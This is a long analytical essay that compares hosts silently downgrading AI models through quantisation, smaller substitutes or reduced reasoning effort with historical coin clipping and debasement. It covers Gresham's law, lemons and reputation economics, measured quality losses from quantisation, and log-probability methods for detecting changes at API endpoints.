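A coin has one content that matters, its silver, which an assayer can measure in grains. Two coins that differ in weight and alloy therefore still have an exact rate of exchange. The difference between two hosts' versions of a model, however, can depend on the subject tested. One study tested hosts on school mathematics, general knowledge and programming, with 100 to 150 questions for each combination of host, model and subject. One host's version of Llama 3.3 70B came close to the others on knowledge but failed badly on multi-step mathematics. The ranking of hosts could reverse from one subject to another.

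Nobody can say that a host's downgraded Llama is worth nine-tenths of the original, because the loss depends on the task. The model may work just as well for a customer who sorts emails and be of little use to one who checks calculations. The host could also defend itself truthfully by quoting a test on which the model does well. Lowndes could propose one tolerance for the whole coinage, two pennyweight in the pound, but anyone setting a tolerance for models has to specify the task.

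A coin's metal content also stays the same, apart from slow wear. He et al. repeated their measurements after 13 days and again after 43. Over the first 13 days, the cheapest host that was both good enough and reliably available changed in 4 of 17 comparisons, mostly because hosts had become available, limited their traffic or left the market, and occasionally because quality had fallen. Prices hardly changed. *The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026) contrasts a model with a diamond, whose grade remains true forever. The paper proposes a graded market in AI answers, and Sarantinos is the founder or an employee of a company in that business.

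A shopkeeper could pass on a clipped shilling at full value, but a customer who gets a bad answer from a model cannot pass the loss on in the same way, and so has a stronger motive to object. However, the customer has less evidence. Lowndes could weigh coins decades after they were clipped, while a customer who suspects that last month's model had been downgraded has only the saved answers and cannot put new questions to it.

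Firms that build products on a model are an exception because, like the shopkeeper, they pass on what they receive, in this case the model's answers. Such a firm loses little from a downgrade until its customers notice. Midwest Frontier AI observes that the legal research tool Lexis+ AI used Claude Sonnet 4, so lawyers may have worked with faulty answers in August 2025 without knowing that Anthropic's model was involved.

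The most obvious difference is that no law makes anyone accept a model. George Selgin's *Gresham's Law* describes how Tudor law threatened people with fines and prison for refusing the king's coin at the value he set. An act passed during the Great Debasement also forbade anyone to take coin above its proclaimed value. When an AI maker withdraws an old version of a closed model, customers can't get it anywhere else, but they can still go to a competitor.

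This difference weakens the comparison with debasement much more than the comparison with clipping. The law never supported clippers, and according to Locke, even someone who offered a clipped coin risked a fine and prison. People accepted clipped coins because weighing them was a nuisance, and they accept quietly quantised models because checking them is also a nuisance. The host in the lower left of the table therefore resembles the clipper quite closely.

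Quantising also differs from clipping in that it can produce a net gain. Every grain of silver the clipper gains is one that someone else will lose. A host that rounds off a model's weights frees computer chips for other work. If the customer's task suffers little, the saving may exceed the loss, and the host and customer could share the gain through a lower price. Doing this silently is objectionable because the host keeps the saving and the customer bears the loss without having agreed to either.

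### Do bad versions drive out good ones?

Thomas Gresham, a merchant and adviser to Elizabeth I, wrote to the queen in 1558 that good and bad coin cannot circulate together. Economists later named after him the rule that bad money drives out good. The rule applies only when both coins pass at the same value, called par. If shopkeepers give more for a full shilling than for a clipped one, the owner of the full shilling has no reason to hoard, melt or export it.

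Economists disagree about what keeps good and bad coins at par. Selgin thinks it is the law. If the state punishes people for distinguishing good coins from bad, buyers do best by paying in bad coins, and sellers expect this and set their prices accordingly. Good coins won where the state couldn't compel anyone. Private mints in California struck gold dollars after the gold rush, and those with reliable coins prospered while the others failed. The florins and ducats of the Italian cities became international money because merchants abroad trusted them.

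Rolnick and Weber (1983), in *Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy*, argue that the rule has too many exceptions to be called a law. They explain which coins disappear from circulation mainly by the inconvenience of using a coin at anything other than its face value. Selgin replies that this inconvenience could drive out either good coins or bad ones, whereas historically it was mostly the good ones that disappeared.

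Li stresses that some people knew more than others about the coins they handled. In Elizabeth's reign, a balance with a set of coin weights cost 37 to 54 pence, when a master mason earned about 7 pence a day. The usual test of a coin's alloy was to rub it on a touchstone, which took skill and was accurate only to two or three percentage points. Merchants and goldsmiths could therefore value coins by weight while most people just counted them, and the merchants could pass their bad coins to people who didn't know the difference.

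Li also shows that bad money did not drive out all the good when the coins' face values more closely matched their silver content. After the government halved the face value of the base coins in August 1551, most of them held about 90% as much silver per pound of face value as the new fine coins, and the two kinds circulated side by side. In January 1559 the mint official Thomas Stanley estimated that £1.2 million of base silver was in use, along with £470,000 of fine gold and silver coins from the previous two reigns.

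No law requires hosted versions of a model to be valued equally, as it did with coins, and hosts don't charge a common price. He and colleagues found that some hosts charged up to 8.8 times as much as others for the same model. But a gateway that treats all hosts of a model as interchangeable, and favours cheaper ones by default, comes close to accepting coins by count instead of weight. A host that gives good answers at high cost then loses business to one that gives bad answers at low cost. It can win that business back only by lowering its price, which may mean running the model at lower numerical precision.

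Good AI models disappear from use differently than good coins do, though. Under Gresham's law, the payer knows both coins and keeps the better one. With AI models, the seller chooses which version to provide and doesn't run the better one. Customers cannot hoard a closed model, and although anyone can download an open one, few have the machines to run it. More hopefully, the market might split, as the coin market did in Li's account. Velde, Weber and Wright, in *A Model of Commodity Money*, show mathematically that light and heavy coins can circulate together when some traders cannot tell them apart. Large customers who test their hosts would be like the merchants with scales.

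Open debasement presents a different problem, which *The Debasement Puzzle* (Rolnick, Velde and Weber 1997, first printed in 1996) describes for England and France. Medieval mints coined only the metal that people chose to bring them. After a debasement the mint usually kept a larger share of the metal, yet people brought far more of it. During the Great Debasement the English mint's activity rose by a factor of 2.8 and provided a quarter of the Crown's revenue. Old and new coins circulated together, and people valued gold coins, and at least sometimes silver ones, by their metal. Mistaking new coins for old ones therefore doesn't easily explain why people paid the king a higher charge to turn heavy coins into light ones.

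The essay rejects the usual explanations for why people brought metal to the mint after a debasement. If prices rose slowly, people would have rushed to spend new coins before shopkeepers noticed, but prices adjusted within weeks and the minting went on for years. Debtors might have wanted light coins to pay old debts cheaply, but they could have bargained with their creditors without involving the king. Minting also surged when rulers raised the standard. Velde, Weber and Wright later offered a possible explanation. In some cases of their model, people do bring metal to the mint after a debasement if the terms are attractive enough.

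The puzzle has no close parallel among AI models. Faster answers, a lower price or the trouble of switching could each explain why customers stay with an openly downgraded model. But the history of coinage shows why steady sales don't prove that a change did no harm, as a maker may claim, or that customers don't know about it, as a critic may claim. People brought great quantities of silver to Henry's mint, and economists still cannot say with confidence whether those people were deceived, compensated or neither.

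### Lemons and reputations

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof compared his theory with Gresham's law and called the analogy "instructive, but not complete". He presumed that buyers and sellers can both tell good coins from bad, whereas in his example, the used-car market, only the seller can tell a good car from a bad one, which Americans call a lemon.

Suppose the quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. Buyers cannot see quality, so they offer a single price *p*. Only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, and those cars have an average quality of *p*/2. To a buyer, they are worth an average of 1.5 × *p*/2, or three-quarters of the price. No buyer accepts that, and lowering the price only makes the owners of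 the better remaining cars withdraw, so no cars sell at any price. Akerlof concluded that the losses from dishonesty include the honest trade it destroys as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

One part of this describes hosted models well, namely that price needn't reflect quality if buyers can't see it. He and colleagues found a median correlation of only +0.05 between a host's price and its accuracy. In their smaller tests, the cheapest host fell more than five percentage points short of the best one in 28% of cases, and the most expensive host did so in 17%. More expensive hosts did tend to be faster in all 21 of the larger comparisons.

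Sarantinos thinks that buyers of AI answers are worse off than Akerlof's used-car buyers. A car's owner eventually learns whether it is a lemon, but a customer may never find out that plausible reasoning was wrong. Economists call such a product a credence good, and theory predicts that its buyers will choose the expensive option to be safe. If the measurements by He and colleagues are typical, buyers who care more about accuracy than speed waste money by doing this. Choosing the most accurate host saved a median of 45% compared with choosing the most expensive one.

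But the market for hosted models has not collapsed, and an experiment suggests this is partly because many users stay and take losses that would make Akerlof's buyers leave. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could make decisions such as spotting fake hotel reviews themselves or hand them to one of ten AI systems, and the researchers varied how many of the systems were lemons. Participants who had no information about quality used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. They learned only slightly over ten rounds, and many kept using the systems despite their losses. When the researchers displayed each system's accuracy but hid a second measure of quality, participants avoided lemons far more often, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons.

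The lemons model also fits badly because a used car is good or bad before its owner thinks of selling it, while a host can choose the quality of its service anew for every request. Economists call it moral hazard when one side can act in ways that the other can't observe. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the idea to billing. A user who reads "Damascus" in a reply can't see whether the model produced the word as two tokens or four, so a provider could charge for four when the model produced two. Users can't see which precision a host chooses either.

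Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises. A seller who passes off poor goods as good ones gains once and then loses its customers. It stays honest if the present value of the profits it would lose exceeds that gain. This requires a price above cost, because a seller in perfect competition only covers its costs, so it has no future profit to lose and will always cheat. Klein and Leffler call the extra that customers pay "protection money". They quote Adam Smith's remark that goldsmiths earn high wages because people have to trust them with precious metal.

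Their model assumes that customers know who the seller is, tell one another about bad experiences and expect the seller to stay in business. An AI maker meets these conditions fairly well. It sells under its own name, its users complain in public forums, and it has years of future sales to protect. But customers of a closed model have no independent copy to compare it with.

A host reached through a gateway is harder to hold responsible, because customers may not know which host answered. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers cannot identify the producer, the damage from poor quality falls on the whole industry. Akerlof's lemons model describes this situation better than the reputation model, which fits as long as customers can see the host's name. Price and accuracy are not linked, which suggests that many hosts are already closer to Akerlof's case, and that customers who pay extra are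 buying speed rather than protection against poor quality.

Unofficial resellers have the least to lose if they are caught cheating. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of 17 of them, reports that they often switch model suppliers or shut down without notice. Klein and Leffler showed that no price premium keeps a seller honest in a period that it knows to be its last.

### When cheating stops paying

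This example uses invented figures to show how often cheating must be detected for concern about reputation to deter it. A host charges 1.00 for a million tokens, which cost it 0.80 to produce at full precision and 0.45 at four bits. The host earns 0.20 if it serves the model honestly and 0.55 if it secretly quantises it, so it gains 0.35 by cheating.

The host sells a million tokens a month and discounts the future at 1% a month, which allows for interest and for the chance that the business ends anyway. Its honest profits from next month onwards are then worth 0.20 ÷ 0.01 = 20.00 today. If customers detect the cheating, they all leave. A month of cheating therefore brings in 0.35 and puts 20.00 at risk, and it stops paying when

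chance of detection × 20.00 > 0.35.

The threshold is a chance of 1.75% a month. It is the same for a host that means to cheat every month until someone catches it, since that host repeats the same bet. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Situation of the host | Future profit at risk | Monthly chance of detection at which cheating stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Price 1.00, steady business | 20.00 | 1.75% |
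| The same, but only a quarter of the customers leave | 5.00 | 7% |
| Competition pushes the price down to 0.85 | 5.00 | 7% |
| Price 1.00, but the host may soon close and discounts at 10% a month | 2.00 | 17.5% |
| Competition pushes the price down to 0.80 | 0 | cheating always pays |

A steady host with a healthy margin will behave well even if customers rarely catch cheats. The margin matters as much as detection, and customers who always pick the cheapest host reduce it. At a price of 0.80, the honest host earns nothing, so it has no profit to lose by cheating. This is Klein and Leffler's result for perfect competition.

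The host can also cheat on only some requests. Zhu and colleagues consider a provider that mixes answers from the real model with answers from a cheaper one. If the host in the example serves a tenth of its traffic from a quantised model, it gains 0.035 a month, and with 20.00 at risk this is profitable as long as the chance of detection is below 0.175%. The chance may well be that low, because an effect one-tenth the size generally takes about a hundred times as many observations to detect. A customer who tests just often enough to deter full cheating would therefore probably miss cheating on a tenth of requests.

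Customers can also make the penalty immediate. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) mentions research on contracts under which customers pay for text according to its tested quality, designed for providers that could secretly substitute cheaper computation. Suppose the customer pays at the end of the month and deducts 0.80 if a test exposes quantisation. Cheating then becomes unprofitable once the test catches it about 44% of the time. The test has to catch cheating far more often than it did when the steady host had a reputation to protect, but the deduction works even if the host plans to close the next day.

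## How much quality a cheaper version loses

The invented host in that example cut its costs by almost half by running a model at four bits. The loss in quality depends on the model, the task and how carefully the host rounds. Researchers have measured this loss for many open models since 2025. Some four-bit versions are practically as good as the original, while others fail at tasks that the usual tests don't cover.

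### How quantisation works

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, but a 4-bit number can take only 16. To fit weights into so few values, the software picks a step size, the scale, that lets the 16 values span the weights in question. It divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that number. When the model runs, the software multiplies the stored number by the scale and gets roughly the old weight back. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats*, give the formula:

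restored weight = clip(round(weight ÷ scale)) × scale

"Clip" moves any number beyond the end of the grid to the last value on it. A signed 4-bit grid runs from −8 to 7, so with a scale of 0.1 a weight of 0.70 just fits. Four weights then fare as follows:

| Weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
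| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

No error here exceeds half a step, but the smallest weight has been rounded to zero. A single large weight causes larger errors in the weights that share its scale. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the scale would have to be 1.0, and the other three weights would all become zero. Software therefore gives each small group of weights, often 32 or 128 of them, its own scale. The GPTQ method also adjusts other weights to make up for the rounding errors, and the AWQ method protects the weights that matter most.

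A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. At 4 bits it takes up 35 gigabytes, plus a little for the scales. The original needs two graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while the rounded version fits in less than half the memory of one.

Besides the weights, hosts can also round the activations and the KV cache. Activations are the intermediate results a model calculates as it processes text, and rounding them lets the chip do its arithmetic at low precision too. The KV cache stores some of these results for all the text so far, so the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, so hosts have more reason to round it when answers are long.

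A host can truthfully advertise 16-bit weights while rounding the cache. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), the small model Qwen-2.5-7B obeyed every instruction in 69.5% of test prompts with a 16-bit cache, but in only 16.8% with a 6-bit one. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) reports that an 8-bit cache hardly affected reasoning models with 14 and 32 billion weights but almost completely broke one with 7 billion. Careful engineering can avoid much of this damage. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) lost no more than about 1% with 4-bit caches when they used the best available method.

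### Models trained at low precision

Instead of leaving a host to round a finished model, a maker can train the model to work at low precision from the start. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) describes a method in which the training software keeps an exact master copy of each weight but multiplies using only the rounded value, so the model learns with the rounding errors present. *QATFactory* (2026) describes a related technique, quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it.

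If the maker sells a model only in a 4-bit version, no better original exists, and a host that runs that version is serving exactly what the maker tested. The low precision is part of the standard, as copper was in a coin whose published recipe called for it. A rule against all 4-bit models would therefore punish honest sellers.

A retrained model can also differ a great deal from a rounded one. Bonsai-27B is a 1-bit model that Prism ML trained from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and released under its own name. Ferrara (2026) reports in *QuantiBias* that only a small fraction of its weights match what direct rounding would have produced. Retraining doesn't always beat good rounding, though. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B kept 95.4% of its average score at 4 bits after quantisation-aware training and 95.7% after rounding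 with GPTQ.

### Average losses and the drop below four bits

Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits almost never reduces its quality much. Zhang and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits, and most methods lost less than 1%. At 4 bits for both, Llama 3.1 8B kept between 87% and 97% of its score, depending on the method.

The most systematic comparison comes from Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, who ran more than 800 evaluations on 76 quantised configurations. They rounded only the weights and measured how much of a model's lead over random guessing survived. These are their results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, rounded with GPTQ:

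| Size of the model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 101% | 71% | 31% | 6% |
| 1.7 billion | 101% | 81% | 44% | 4% |
| 4 billion | 100% | 95% | 72% | 3% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 96% | 81% | 2% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 98% | 88% | 8% |

Larger models tolerate more rounding, which helps buyers because hosts mostly sell models bigger than any in the table. At 2 bits, size no longer helps. At 3 bits, the method matters as much as size. Llama 3 8B kept 39% of its lead with plain rounding and 88% with the best of four methods. Such differences may help explain why He and colleagues found different accuracy under the same precision label.

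Averages also hide differences between tasks. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B at several precisions. Its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 63% at full precision to 61% at 4 bits and 49% at 3 bits. On school arithmetic problems, it fell from 57% to 51% and then to 10%. These problems take several steps, and one wrong step can spoil the answer. A model that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time solves 90% of problems, but at 95% per step it solves only 60%. Liu and colleagues likewise found that scores fell up to four times as much on hard competition problems as on primary-school ones.

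The number of bits in a version's name is unreliable. Ferrara measured the files of several popular builds and found that those labeled "3-bit" stored 4.0 to 4.3 bits per weight, because their makers keep sensitive parts at higher precision. This helps explain why studies disagree about how many bits a model can lose before its quality drops. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), which tested three models on tasks in Polish, found that the drop begins below 3 bits, with no steady decline above that point.

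### Losses that averages miss at four bits

A host can save a lot by running a model at four-bit precision, and the usual benchmark scores hardly change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that quantised substitutes are hard to recognise from outside, and the small change in scores is one reason. The quality losses are concentrated in particular kinds of work.

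A cheaper version of a model can lose quality on long documents. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 9,700 items, many of which required finding a fact in a text of up to 128,000 tokens. Averaged over all tasks, three 4-bit quantization methods lowered scores by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. The method with the largest loss is the default in widely used software. It lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59 points on a retrieval test in 26 languages, but raised the score of Qwen-2.5 72B, a model of about the same size, by 0.6 points.

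The same method lowered scores by at most 4.6 points in English, 8.4 in languages with little written material online, such as Swahili and Tamil, and 14 in the larger languages other than English. A host that tests only in English could miss most of the loss.

In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), rounding to 4 bits reduced accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions by between 0 and 19.7%. BioMistral-7B lost the most, even though it was trained specifically for medicine. Two attempts to recover the lost accuracy improved results on one medical test but worsened them on another for four of the five models.

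The clearest case of hidden damage involves agents, models that act by calling software tools. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma-4-31B at 16-bit and 4-bit precision, using 456 conversations with simulated phone-company customers at each. The model solved 66.7% of the cases at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a difference well within chance. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Most of these tools belonged to the customer, such as the switch for a phone's flight mode.

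The final score barely moved because the test ends a conversation only after ten failed calls, which usually gave the model time to recover. When the researchers recalculated the results with a limit of two failures, the gap between the versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. An agent that makes payments or deletes files may get only one attempt. The quantised agent also made 29% more tool calls per conversation, so a customer who pays by the token would have paid for some of the extra mistakes.

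Jang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Rounding the weights causes small changes in the probabilities of the possible next tokens. If the right token is much more probable than the others, these changes hardly matter, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can make the wrong one more probable. Quantisation should therefore mostly worsen faults that the model already has. In this test, all but 3 of the 1,646 wrong calls at 4 bits named a tool that the 16-bit version had also wrongly called. Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-27B almost never made this mistake, either at full precision or at 4 bits.

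But the explanation doesn't predict the size of the damage. A second Gemma model started with the same share of wrong calls and got only slightly worse. Across ten combinations of model and task, wrong calls rose significantly in two, and only the first Gemma model's rise was large. The pattern may extend to programming, since *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also found that 4-bit coding agents could keep their final accuracy while using tools differently and failing in different ways.

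Evidence on bias and safety also suggests that lower precision makes models worse, with smaller effects at 4 bits. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three small models 12,148 questions that the accompanying text didn't answer, such as which of two people was bad with technology, so the right answer was always that nobody could tell. They asked each question five times and selected those to which the full-precision model never gave a stereotyped answer. The 8-bit versions gave a stereotyped answer at least once to under 1% of these questions, the 4-bit versions to 2.2–5.6% and the 3-bit versions to 6–21%.

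Rath and Maliakkal regard these as new biases. But five attempts cannot show that the model lacked a tendency before, and the full-precision model would give some stereotyped answers by chance if tested again. The very low rate at 8 bits suggests that chance explains little of the rise at 4 bits. Near-ties of the kind Jang and colleagues describe could explain more of it.

Ferrara tested larger models by asking them to continue articles that opened with a stereotype. At full precision, Qwen3.6-27B contradicted the stereotype or declined to continue in 86% of its answers. Versions that actually stored 4 bits or more per weight stayed within 5 percentage points of their originals. At 2.8 bits and below, the share of such answers fell by 25 to 54 points.

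### Smaller models and shorter reasoning

A seller who swaps in a smaller model or cuts reasoning effort causes a different pattern of losses. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores for its two open models at three levels of effort, which makes it possible to compare the two ways of saving:

| Test (score in %) | 120b, high effort | 120b, medium | 120b, low | 20b, high effort |
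|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 92.5 | 80.0 | 50.4 | 91.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.0 | 88.0 | 85.9 | 85.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 80.1 | 73.1 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 62.4 | 52.6 | 47.9 | 60.7 |
| Retail customer service (Tau-Bench) | 67.8 | 62.0 | 49.4 | 54.8 |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 57.6 | 55.9 | 53.0 | 42.5 |

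Reducing the large model's effort from high to low lowers its mathematics score by 42 points, far more than most 4-bit rounding does, but lowers its general knowledge score by only 4. The small model at high effort nearly matches the large one in mathematics but does much worse on health questions. A buyer who tests only mathematics would therefore notice the reduced effort but not a switch to the small model at high effort.

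Effort doesn't always help. On a second customer-service test, about airlines, the small model scored 42.6% at medium effort and 38.0% at high.

A smaller model made to copy a larger one can sometimes match it. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) presents a model derived from gpt-oss-120b with about 73% of its weights. Its average score across a set of tests was 100.8% of the original's at high reasoning effort and 108.2% at low effort. The developers ran these tests themselves, and an average can hide a loss on one task, as it does with quantisation. But if the result holds for a buyer's own work, a host that secretly served this model would deceive the buyer about which model they were using, but the swap would not be a downgrade.

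### When a lower score misleads

A model's score can also fall because its behavior has changed, even if it is no less able. The best-known dispute about this began in the summer of 2023, when many users believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared GPT-4's March and June versions on several tasks, including deciding whether a number was prime. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

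The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the 500 numbers in the test were all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version almost always guessed "prime", the June version almost always guessed "composite", and neither really did the calculation. They thought the model's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence in the test that it had lost a capability.

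Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. In the revised study of October 2023, accuracy still fell, from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, which called nearly every number composite. The March version had recognised about 70% of the composites, so it hadn't just been guessing "prime".

The two teams probably disagree in large part because they tested different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, and more than nine in ten composites of that size have a factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognize composites with a small factor but not the harder ones without one.

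The June version had also stopped working through the problem. Its answers averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in March, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The March version scored only 59.6% when the researchers didn't ask for steps, so the missing steps can account for about three-quarters of the fall. Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed the change but thought it irrelevant, because even when the model wrote out steps, it usually only appeared to check the factors.

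On programming tasks, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version often put other text around the code, and such an answer failed even if the code itself was right. A person could quickly delete the extra text, but software that ran the answers automatically would have broken. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that changed behaviour can hurt users as much as lost ability. The effect on buyers is what counts in deciding whether a model has been downgraded, because buyers pay for answers and get little use from an ability that their usual prompts no longer bring out.

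But the study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered separately, so it didn't show a silent downgrade. It also didn't claim that OpenAI had cut quality on purpose. Some results improved. GPT-3.5, the older model, rose from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime number test.

Studies of quantisation face the same problem. Mekala and colleagues found that a 4-bit Llama 3.1 70B scored lower on writing factual biographies mainly because it gave no checkable facts in 52% of cases, up from 29%. The test counts this as failure, but some users would prefer it to invented facts. The scoring rule can also reverse a result. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) tested how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B recovered when a tool briefly failed. With one prompt, the 4-bit version led by 17.5 points when Hu scored each version only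 on the tasks it could do without faults. They tied on the tasks that both could do, and the 8-bit version led by 28.3 points over all tasks. The last figure matters most to a buyer, since a task that the model can't do at all is also a failure.

### How large a loss is material

Researchers have set thresholds for judging differences in scores for their own purposes. Liu and colleagues call a drop of up to 1% "lossless", 1–3% "fair" and 3% or more "risky". Zhang and colleagues adopt the same bands. Ferrara fails a version if it gets at least 3 points worse on the main measures of bias and the change is unlikely to be due to chance. Jang and colleagues treat two final scores as equivalent if they can show that the difference is smaller than 7.5 points.

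All of these are looser than the 0.8% tolerance that Lowndes proposed for silver coins, which makes sense because repeated tests of a model vary more than repeated weighings of a coin. When Jang and colleagues repeated a run of 456 conversations with nothing changed, the average score moved by about 1.5 points. Detecting a small loss also takes many questions. A tester who draws separate questions for each version needs about 2,900 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%. Using the same questions for both versions reduces that number.

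The same drop in percentage points increases errors by a larger proportion when the original score is higher. A fall from 98% to 95% raises errors from 2 in 100 to 5, so a firm that corrects them has two and a half times as many to correct. A fall from 50% to 47% raises errors from 50 in 100 to 53, an increase of only 6%.

A workable standard could count a loss as material if the model's score on a named task falls by at least 3 points or its errors at least double. The task would be one that the maker advertised or that buyers commonly use the model for. The tester would have to rule out chance and run the same test on the model as its maker released it, rather than rely on a published score that may come from a different set-up. Errors would include wrong final answers and mistakes along the way, such as wrong tool calls.

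Under this standard, 8-bit weights would usually pass. The 4-bit Gemma agent would pass on its final score but fail on its tool calls. Cutting gpt-oss-120b from high to medium effort would be material for mathematics but not for general knowledge, where it lowers the score by only 2 points. The 3% drop that Anthropic measured in Claude Code would be borderline.

The rule about doubled errors is the more debatable half. It would also apply to Qwen-3.5-27B, whose rate of wrong tool calls rose from 0.26% to 1.21% at 4 bits, which is still only about one call in eighty. Few customers would care if a wrong call only meant trying again, but most would want to know if it could send money to the wrong account.

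## Downgrading by hosts and resellers

To apply such a standard, a customer must first notice that the model has changed. When someone other than the maker runs the model, neither the customer nor the maker can see what the host is doing. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues present a cheap way to detect changes from outside, which they used to monitor commercial services for more than four months.

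### One token an hour

Their method uses the probabilities that a model calculates before the software picks the next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A log probability of 0 means certainty, −0.7 means about 50% and −2.3 means about 10%. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the list of probabilities, whichever token comes back. Retraining or rounding alters most of a model's weights, so it shifts the probabilities even after a meaningless prompt.

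The probabilities also vary a little when the host has changed nothing. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly affects the arithmetic, as does the chip that happens to do the work. The researchers therefore take many readings and compare averages. An invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Average log probability, first day | Second day | Difference |
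|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.7 (50%) | −0.9 (41%) | 0.2 |
| B | −1.4 (25%) | −1.1 (33%) | 0.3 |
| C | −2.3 (10%) | −2.7 (7%) | 0.4 |

The average difference is 0.3. To find out whether chance could explain it, the researchers pool the readings from both days and repeatedly split them at random into two groups, calculating the difference each time. If the random groups rarely differ by as much as 0.3, something has probably changed.

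Tests of the log-probability method used five small open models and 58 altered versions of each, made by retraining the model slightly, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The method reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024. Asking the model 100 algebra questions worked only once a sixteenth of the weights were gone, and comparing samples of its writing worked only once half were. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks costs $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the writing samples. None of the altered versions was quantised, although the rounding errors from quantisation resemble random noise.

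Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 endpoints, each an address where one company serves one model, and collected 1.7 million responses. They could not confirm which changes were real, so they set a strict threshold. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's and counted a change only if the average difference was above 1.0 and far outside the endpoint's usual variation. A difference of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at 7 of the 10 companies.

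| Company | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, but most of the endpoints served such models, so the rates are more informative. The six independent hosts of open models (Fireworks, Lambda, Crusoe, Nebius, Chutes and Hyperbolic) together had about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. A customer might expect the opposite, since the weights of an open model are public.

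The researchers had asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

These findings don't show that the models got worse, because repairing a fault or raising the precision also shifts the probabilities. On one Chutes endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. The method also can't show why a host made a change, and it can miss some downgrades. Shortening long answers may leave the first token unchanged, and mild rounding may have too small an effect to reach the threshold.

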